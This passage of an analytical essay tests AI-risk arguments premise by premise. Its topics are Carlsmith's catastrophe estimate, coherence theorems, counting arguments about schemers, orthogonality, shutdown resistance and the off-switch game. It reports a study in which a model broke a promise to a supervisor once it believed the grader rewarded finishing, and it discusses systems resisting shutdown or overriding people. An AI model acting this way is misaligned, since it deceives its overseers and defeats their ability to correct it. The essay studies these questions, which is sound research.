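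Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and one of the invited reviewers, applies the objection to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give about 50% at each step, so their answer depends mainly on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects it reflects the method more than the evidence.

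Soares tried both versions. He got 77% with Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises. His estimate fell eight points even though he was trying to avoid the bias, which is some evidence that the bias exists. But he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart, so the number of premises explains little of their disagreement. Carlsmith's answers to the three-premise version also multiply to about 5%, although this is weaker evidence because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

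Soares's more serious complaint is that Carlsmith listed what catastrophe requires instead of what survival requires. In his example of the reverse, humanity might survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take safety seriously and are good at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. A cautious person could apparently reach either 5% or 77.5%, depending on whether they listed the requirements for catastrophe or for survival.

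Carlsmith replied that survival does not require all three conditions. Researchers who weren't especially good might still solve an easy problem. This is a good answer, and it suggests testing any such list by checking whether the outcome could happen without each item. Carlsmith's list does better on that test than Soares's. It is hard to imagine power-seeking AI systems causing an existential catastrophe without disempowering humanity. It is easier to imagine them causing one even if the alignment difficulty premise is false, and both men mention such cases, including a company releasing a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith doubts that these cases make up most of the risk.

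Carlsmith also argues that some claims do require many things to be true, such as a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Refusing to multiply the probabilities there would be a mistake. Where premises share a cause, he would make the cause a premise itself. In Trump's case, that means asking first whether he was an unusually effective campaigner and then how likely he was to win in each case, as the model of strong and weak candidates does.

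### Judging the argument whole

Leaving an argument in one piece can also be risky because it can hide how many separate claims the argument depends on, as Carlsmith pointed out in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Psychologists have good evidence that people overlook this.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. In one version, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). They seem to have started from the 90% and not come down far enough. People made the opposite mistake when one success in several tries was enough. They preferred the single draw from the half-red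 bag to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the second bet wins 52% of the time.

Writing down the probability of each premise seems to help. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people overestimated conjunctive probabilities less when they had a memory aid showing the probability of each part. More experience with the separate events did not reduce the overestimation. A numbered list of premises with a probability beside each is this kind of memory aid.

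Some people even judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own, which is impossible. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that this mistake occurs at rates of 80% or more for some events but is very rare for others. Multiplying the probabilities prevents it, because the product can't be larger than any of them.

But multiplying probabilities doesn't correct errors in the estimates. *Naive probability* (2015) found that people's estimates for single one-off events, for pairs of events, and for one event given another were inconsistent with each other. A reader who can't estimate P(B given A) consistently won't get a reliable answer by multiplying that estimate by another probability.

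The wording of a question also changes the probabilities people assign. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge a possibility more likely when the question spells out the forms it could take, and less likely when the question spells out the alternatives. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, without giving any new facts about mortality, the average answers added up to 73%.

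This could affect an argument like Carlsmith's in either direction. A reader who thinks of ways each premise could be false is listing alternatives to catastrophe, and will probably lower the estimate. A writer can raise the estimate by listing many routes to disaster, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes as the reverse of Silver's mistake. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%. If a reader gives each route 5% because 1% seems too confident, that chance rises to about 40%.

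### When breaking an estimate up helps

In 1994, the forecasting researchers Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong published the most direct test of whether breaking a problem into parts makes estimates more accurate. They gave 280 people ten numerical problems and collected 1,078 estimates, some made directly and others by estimating parts and multiplying them. Breaking the problem up improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but it often made estimates worse on other problems. This makes sense because someone who can't judge a number in the hundreds of millions may still have a fair idea of its parts, while someone who already knows the rough answer only adds errors by estimating each part.

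It's unclear which kind of problem an AI catastrophe resembles. People have little idea of its probability, which favours breaking the estimate into parts. But MacGregor and Armstrong's participants were estimating quantities that somebody could look up, and an error in one part of such a problem need not affect the others. In a chain like Carlsmith's, a reader who is too optimistic about human institutions will probably be too optimistic about both major failures and disempowerment, and multiplying the probabilities will compound the error.

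The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the odds of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), and Yudkowsky had called the estimate "ridiculous". Kaufman points out that businesses routinely use the method to predict sales. If 40% of a website's visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 2% of visitors buy it. Kaufman says that such predictions are much better than direct guesses of the final rate. They work because the business can count the people who reach each step, so every rate already takes the earlier steps into account. Nobody has such counts for AI catastrophes. Kaufman also admits that an early version of the cryonics estimate had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

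Someone who has to multiply without such data can at least check the result. In its survey, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their product differed from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. If the gap is large, the premises are worth rechecking, since either figure could be wrong. It also helps to write out what the opposite conclusion would require, as Soares did, and to add a separate estimate for routes to the conclusion that the premises leave out. If two premises would probably be true or false together, it is better to combine them or name the cause they share.

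None of these checks shows that a total is accurate, and nobody can score Carlsmith's or the superforecasters' totals until the catastrophe happens or 2070 passes without it. The probabilities for individual premises are useful sooner. For example, Wallace and the engineer could learn within a few years whether AI developers respond to small accidents, and one of them might then have to revise a probability.

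## What has premise-by-premise analysis shown about how AI systems might form goals?

Premise-by-premise analysis has found a doubtful step in each of three well-known arguments about the goals of AI systems, but it has not shown whether their conclusions are true. Those goals matter to estimates like Carlsmith's because the difficulty of alignment depends largely on which goals training produces. His reviewers disagreed widely about that difficulty.

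The three arguments are an unrepresentative sample because they are all famous and each has a published objection to a numbered version. Nobody seems to have tested the method by giving some readers the prose and others the numbered list. We can therefore use these cases to see how the method exposes a gap, but not to estimate how often it finds one that careful reading would miss.

### Will capable systems maximise expected utility?

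An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the option with the highest total. If a picnic is worth 10 in sunshine and nothing in rain, and the chance of sun is 60%, the picnic scores 6 and beats a film worth 5.

According to the coherence argument, highly capable AI systems will behave like this, because a system that didn't would accept choices that leave it worse off for sure. The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks this reasoning, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). One prose version that appears in Thornley's post appeals to results in game theory which supposedly show that "any agent without a consistent utility function is exploitable in some sense". As a numbered list, the argument is roughly this:

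1. Certain theorems, known as coherence theorems, show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who accept the conclusion often go on to argue that such systems would gather resources and resist being shut down.

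Thornley's target is the first premise. Writers on AI safety had cited several theorems in support of it, so Thornley looked up each one.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
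| Savage | Much the same, but with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can sell a sure loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
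| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes from the start that preferences meet two of the four conditions |

The most important of the four conditions is completeness. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still fail this condition, because, as Thornley points out, there are two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one as soon as it contains eleven. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra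 dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

Preferential gaps look dangerous in a sequence of choices that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. With the egg and the album, it goes like this:

```
FIRST CHOICE
|
+-- Take the egg and a dollar.
|
+-- Go on to the SECOND CHOICE.
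      |
      +-- Take the egg without the dollar.
      |
      +-- Take the wedding album.
```

The agent doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so it may go on to the second choice. There it doesn't prefer the album to the plain egg, so it may take the plain egg. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, although it knew all the choices from the beginning.

But the agent's preferences also allow it to take the album, and then it loses nothing it cares about. Thornley therefore proposes that such agents follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has passed up the egg and dollar will take the album rather than the plain egg.

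Thornley also argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its own preferences. Suppose it did. At the second choice, the policy would have to rule out some option X, because X is worse than something the agent turned down, and leave only Y, which the agent likes even less than X. Y would then also be worse than what the agent turned down. Since every option at the second choice would be worse than something available at the first, an agent that foresaw this would never have gone on. The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance what offers it will get, can plan backwards from the last one, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Without that knowledge, an agent might go on and find only worse versions of what it had turned down. But that could also happen to an expected-utility maximiser, and the cause would be missing information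 rather than the agent's preferences.

Some critics replied that Thornley's title goes too far, since the theorems exist and apply to agents that are coherent in particular ways. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the first premise is true. A more useful challenge was to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley has tried to meet it by designing agents that use preferential gaps to stay correctable. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page also lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, so people have kept looking for a theorem that would help.

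Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments give a reason to expect a push towards goal-directed behaviour. Goal-directed behaviour here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Thornley's policy doesn't refute this conclusion, because a push can exist even if agents could escape it. But it leaves open how strong the push is and whether training produces agents with preferential gaps anyway. Theorems about preferences can't answer these questions about AI systems on their own.

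The numbered version helped by putting the claim about theorems on its own line, where a reader would naturally ask which theorems it meant. Thornley says authors had been hazy about this and that the mistake had lasted more than a decade. But the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules would not have caught it, because the false premise was stated openly. Somebody had to look up the theorems, which a specialist in decision theory could have done after reading the prose version. Chang's choice sequence was already ten years old when Stephen Omohundro published the 2007 paper that Thornley thinks was probably the source of the error.

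The list does reveal a smaller gap that Thornley doesn't pursue. The first premise is about what agents are *liable* to do, while the second is about what they *will* do. An agent could be liable to lose a dollar in Chang's sequence but never meet anyone who offers that sequence. For the argument to be valid, the second premise must be that advanced systems won't even be liable to choose dominated strategies, which is harder to believe.

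### Does training probably produce a schemer?

Even if advanced systems do pursue goals consistently, we can't infer from that which goals they will have. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a system might do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and calls such a system a schemer. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins during each episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A system that values gold coins or the reward itself will do well. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time might also collect coins, so that its trainers leave its goal alone and it can make paperclips later. So might a system that wants staples, happiness, or almost anything else in the long run.

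Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps:

1. To do well in training, a system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can do well with any of a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve them.
3. So, among the possible systems that do well, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

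The third step is about how many possible systems there are, and the fourth is about which of them training will produce. A reader who applies the Rabbit Rule will ask where "probably" came from. The simplest premise that would supply it is that training is equally likely to produce any of the systems that do well. Carlsmith's version makes this assumption implicitly, in the phrase "other things being equal".

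Carlsmith noticed the problem himself. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten Mexican food last night, because he may like it better. Most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, yet factories build cars all the time. Carlsmith also gives a numerical example. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, and each step of training can at least halve the range of goals that remain. A hundred steps would be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and he thinks a very large training run may take more than a million. (He made up the 2¹⁰⁰.)

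He therefore relies on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits this argument is unprincipled, but it is part of why he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than a human, aware of its situation, and trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

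Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against both versions with a parody. A neural network that memorises its training examples can do anything with new ones, whereas one that has learned the underlying rule must get the new ones right too. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn the rule, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that memorise and fail on anything new.

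Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 problems out of 100 million. The number of possible functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. The network still learned to add, even though bad networks are possible and not hard to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these often lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

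Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it can be oriented in countless ways, and if every orientation were equally likely, it would often come to rest on a corner. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

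The parody defeats the strict argument because it has the same form and a false conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence for the 0.1% figure. Networks that memorise do badly on new examples, so experimenters can catch them. A successful schemer would do well on new examples too, since it would still be trying to look good. So when networks pass such tests, as they usually do, we learn little about why they pass. A training process that tends to produce general rules rather than memorised answers need not also tend to produce honest goals rather than hidden ones.

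In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several people reply that the count was never meant to treat all goals equally. One should weight each possible goal by how strongly training favours it, for example because it is simpler, and add up the weights:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers' goals × their average weight) / (number of other goals × their average weight)

If there are 1,000 schemers' goals for every other goal, but training favours each of the others 1,000 times as strongly, the odds are even. If training favours them 10,000 times as strongly, the odds of a schemer fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A sceptic in the same discussion asks what the counting adds. This is a good question, because anyone who knew the weights could add them up, and without them the formula can give almost any answer.

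Carlsmith roughly estimated how much each factor matters. A schemer can have a very simple goal, which takes up less of the network's capacity. But he estimates that even a complicated concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a large network's capacity, so the saving is tiny. A schemer also has to work out that it should play along with training. If that takes ten steps of reasoning in a network that can do fewer than 10,000 in a row, it uses about 0.1% of the network's reasoning capacity, a thousand times the saving. He guesses that these two factors together would make training less likely to produce schemers, though he calls this a toy calculation and isn't sure it applies to real systems.

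The numbered form made the parody easy to write, because Belrose and Pope could keep the four lines and replace the schemers with networks that memorise. The form did not reveal anything specialists had missed. Carlsmith credits the car parts example to Ben Garfinkel and discussed the hidden assumption a few paragraphs after the numbered list. Anyone who worked on neural networks would also have known that the networks usually do more than memorise their training examples. Later writers have made the assumption explicit. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) includes the condition "absent any strong reason" to expect otherwise in the argument itself, so the dispute is now about whether there is such a reason.

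### What training seems to favour

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence about the weights. It studied reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that cares about doing what its developers intended will behave identically to one that cares about pleasing the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

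Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

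| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar trend, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, in harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between the users' preferences and the leadership's and left the grader out, the model's behaviour changed much less during training. So the model had not simply become more obedient to anyone the documents described.

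The online summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a check in which researchers trained three versions of another model to flatter a known party (the user, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each time. Models that a separate group had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than before. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

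These results undermine the premise that training is equally likely to produce any goal. During the o3 run, the model moved towards a specific behaviour, doing what it expected the grader to reward. Carlsmith classes a system that values reward for its own sake as a non-schemer, so if that describes o3, training favoured a goal that would be rare under the strict counting argument. But a schemer would also try to please the grader, to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two. The study therefore doesn't show whether schemers are likely. The results aren't very reassuring either way, since the late model broke its promise when it had learned that the grader would reward this and that the developers would not want it.

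*Physics of RL* offers a toy mathematical model as an explanation. Working out what the grader will reward can help in every kind of task, while a trick that works in only one kind earns reward only there. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can take over even if it is very unlikely at the start, but the less likely it is, the more varied training must be. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because this strategy scores well in many environments.

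If the toy model is right, the weight of a goal depends partly on how developers choose the training tasks. It may also depend on the model's state before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the model's starting point shapes what training amplifies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) supports the older idea of weighting by simplicity. Its theory predicts that training should move from simple policies that fall well short of the maximum reward to complex ones that come closer to it, and an experiment in a small grid world showed this pattern. However, a grid world is very different from a language model, and none of this work estimates how much weight training gives to schemers' goals as a group.

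### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing in both premises?

Another famous argument doesn't need to predict which goals training will produce. According to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system might want nothing except paperclips. If people also lose control of AI once it far exceeds human intelligence, the result could be the end of humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

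1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. They mark the two senses with subscripts, which makes the problem easy to see. The Desert Bank proof has the same fault, because "bank" changes meaning halfway through.

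Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, so a system that outdoes people at almost everything should be able to do this too. Using instrumental intelligence in both premises makes the first doubtful instead. A program that plays superhuman Go is no threat, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can think of bribery couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

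Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent system could think about its final goal, but argues that it would use its current goal to judge any change. Suppose a system that wants paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will almost always be the one it already has. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and promised to maintain a huge heap of them if it did. The system would then agree to change because doing so would serve its old goal.

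Häggström also thinks that "realise" is ambiguous between considering a statement and believing it. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider the statement that killing people is bad, but it might not believe it, since intelligence also helps a thinker reject false statements. If "bad" just means "bad for winning at Go", the statement is false whenever killing people doesn't affect the game.

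This reply works only if there is no moral truth that would move every sufficiently intelligent being. Häggström grants that the argument for existential risk would probably fail if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. Even then, the moral facts might favour replacing humanity with something happier. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility reduces the risk without removing it. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

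That assumption connects this dispute with the other two. Belrose and Pope reject it, at least in the form Häggström needs. They expect AI systems to learn many habits that are triggered by different situations, and regard a "goal" as a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. Such a system might have no fixed standard for judging a change of goal, in which case Häggström's paperclip example would not apply to it. The coherence argument was supposed to show that advanced systems would outgrow this messiness, but no theorem supports it any longer. Müller and Cannon's objection has led to the better question of whether a system that can reflect on its goals would keep them, but philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

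A specialist could probably have found the ambiguity in the prose. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's separate definitions of superintelligence and intelligence, which don't match, and mention Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 discussion of the odd idea that a machine could be superintelligent and also lack common sense. Putting the premises on adjacent lines makes the repeated word easier to notice, but the argument would still have passed the Holding Hands Rule, since "intelligence" seems to appear in both premises. The rules for finding hidden premises involve matching words, so a reader still has to check that the words mean the same thing each time.

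The Rabbit Rule does catch a different fault, which is that "existential risk" appears in the conclusion but in neither premise. The missing premise is that an uncontrollable system might have a goal whose pursuit would wipe out humanity. Cannon's prose summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, includes this step, but the numbered version leaves it out. Writing the step down also raises the question of how likely such a goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the slide from the claim that intelligence *could* go with hostile goals, which is easy to defend, to a much stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. The orthogonality thesis supports only the first claim, and estimating the likelihood requires going back to the evidence about training.

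## What has premise-by-premise analysis shown about whether AI systems would accept correction?

A system with a bad goal is less dangerous if people can switch it off or change it. One well-known argument is that an AI system with almost any goal will resist shutdown. Another is that a system unsure of what people want has good reason to allow shutdown. Premise-by-premise analysis shows that these arguments are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about the system's goal. It can't show which assumption will be true of future systems, and experiments have provided only limited evidence so far.

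### The shutdown argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm. He later reduced the point to a single sentence about a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, it should try to stay on. Omohundro adds that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the same reasoning to almost any expected-utility maximiser, since it can usually score higher by continuing to run. In prose, the general argument is:

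> An AI system can do nothing for its goal once it is off. So a system with almost any goal will resist shutdown.

The Rabbit Rule requires a premise containing "resist". The simplest is that a system resists whatever would set back its goal, but this is false of many systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down, and couldn't stop them if it did. A more plausible premise is that a system resists whatever it *expects* to set back its goal, if it is *able* to. The Holding Hands Rule then requires premises about what the system expects and what it is able to do. The rules lead to these premises only after somebody has noticed that the simpler version is false.

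```
An advanced AI system will resist shutdown.
|
+-- REASON
      (hidden) The system expects shutdown to set back its goal.
        +-- REASON
              A system can do nothing for its goal once it is off.
              (hidden) The goal depends on what the system does
              from now on.
                +-- OBJECTION: If the goal is to do what people
                    want, shutdown may serve it.
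              (hidden) The system can foresee shutdown and its
              effects.
      (hidden) The system is able to resist shutdown.
      (hidden) A system resists whatever it expects to set back
      its goal, if it is able to.
        +-- OBJECTION: It may care more about something else.
```

The prose version stated only one of these six premises. The premises about foresight and ability are not true of MuZero, but they are the ones that progress in AI is most likely to make true. A system that can plan a long project and use a computer can probably work out that somebody might switch it off, and it may find ways to prevent that.

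The premise that the goal depends on future action is easier for designers to influence. A program whose only goal is to win its current game of chess loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Carissa Cullen, not the Cullen who taught the Princeton seminar, with Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals that exploit this. One is to give a system goals with a time limit, so that it eventually prefers to shut down. Another is to make shutdown itself the goal and have the system do useful work to earn it.

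The last premise in the map is the most doubtful, because a system may have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds the same gap in Bostrom's version of the argument. Bostrom says that certain things, such as survival, would help achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

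Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that the conclusion is too weak to show that AI threatens humanity's survival. That threat would require systems to resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back most goals that involve people, so a system with such goals would have a strong reason to stop. This is a good objection to the claim that *almost any* goal leads to dangerous resistance. But a system would act on that reason only if it recognised the danger, and people are most likely to need an off switch when a system has misjudged what it is doing.

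### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of how shutdown might serve a system's goal. In the model, a robot's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

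Suppose the robot is an AI travel assistant deciding whether to move a customer to an earlier flight. The change has a 0.8 chance of being welcome, which would make it worth +10, and a 0.2 chance of moving a customer who needs the later flight, which would make it worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20), or 4. If the assistant waits and the customer always decides correctly, only the good change goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The assistant therefore does better by its own standards if it lets the customer switch it off.

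Now suppose that the customer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, blocking a good change or allowing a bad one. The value of waiting becomes:

(0.8 × 10 × (1 − e)) − (0.2 × 20 × e) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the customer decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth 2, so the assistant should just change the flight. The formula shows that the claim "a machine that is unsure what we want will let us switch it off" also depends on how often we decide wrongly, a condition the prose leaves out.

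The required reliability rises quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Chance that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An assistant that is 99% sure it is right should therefore ignore a customer who makes mistakes 3% of the time. This is also better for the customer if the assistant's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the assistant will override people just when they need to correct it.

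Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Their example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. They also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This model is more realistic than a fixed error rate and would make waiting more attractive in the flight example, where wrongly allowing the change is the worse mistake.

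As a list, the argument is:

1. The system wants whatever the person wants.
2. The system isn't certain what that is.
3. The person's decisions are reliable enough, given how uncertain the system is.
4. Therefore, the system does better by its own standards if it lets the person switch it off.

A reader can infer that the system *will* allow shutdown only by adding the premise that it does whatever it expects will best serve its goal. The shutdown argument relies on much the same premise. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions because the systems in them have different goals. When someone reaches for the off switch, the travel assistant learns something about what the customer wants, but a chess robot learns nothing about chess.

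Soares and colleagues had already questioned whether programmers could get the first premise right. A system's uncertainty helps only if it covers the mistake that people want to correct. Suppose the programmers define what people want as inner satisfaction and leave the system to find out what produces it. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. It wouldn't treat their protests as evidence that inner satisfaction was the wrong target, because the programmers had built that target in.

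Too much uncertainty causes a different problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will nearly always wait, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

The premise about reliability is also harder to satisfy when the system knows more than the person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI can always defer to a rational person who sees everything, but it has no incentive to defer if it sees everything that the person sees. Obvious remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the AI less willing to defer. This result is worrying because people want advanced AI systems partly for knowledge that people lack.

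### Theorems as a guide to design

Thornley lists conditions that together lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button, and asks which of them a designer could do without. In the basic set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. These actions affect only the probability that the button gets pressed.

Thornley's First Theorem concerns agents that meet the first six conditions in the table. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it prefers what it expects to happen when someone presses the button, it will try to get the button pressed.

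| Condition | What it requires | Could a designer drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Possibly, but known designs that do this have other faults |
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | No, because it would be useless |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button | A natural choice, but hard to train reliably |
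| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Shifting probability between prospects the agent is indifferent about makes no difference to it | Perhaps, but this is unlikely to help |
| Transitivity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z | Perhaps, but this is unlikely to help |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher probability of whatever it prefers | No, because it couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
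| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | Thornley's preferred option |

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent with complete preferences will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines such an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. It therefore can't be indifferent between a short run with three facts and both a long run with three and a long run with four, because it would then have to be indifferent between the two long runs, and it prefers the one with four. Since it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

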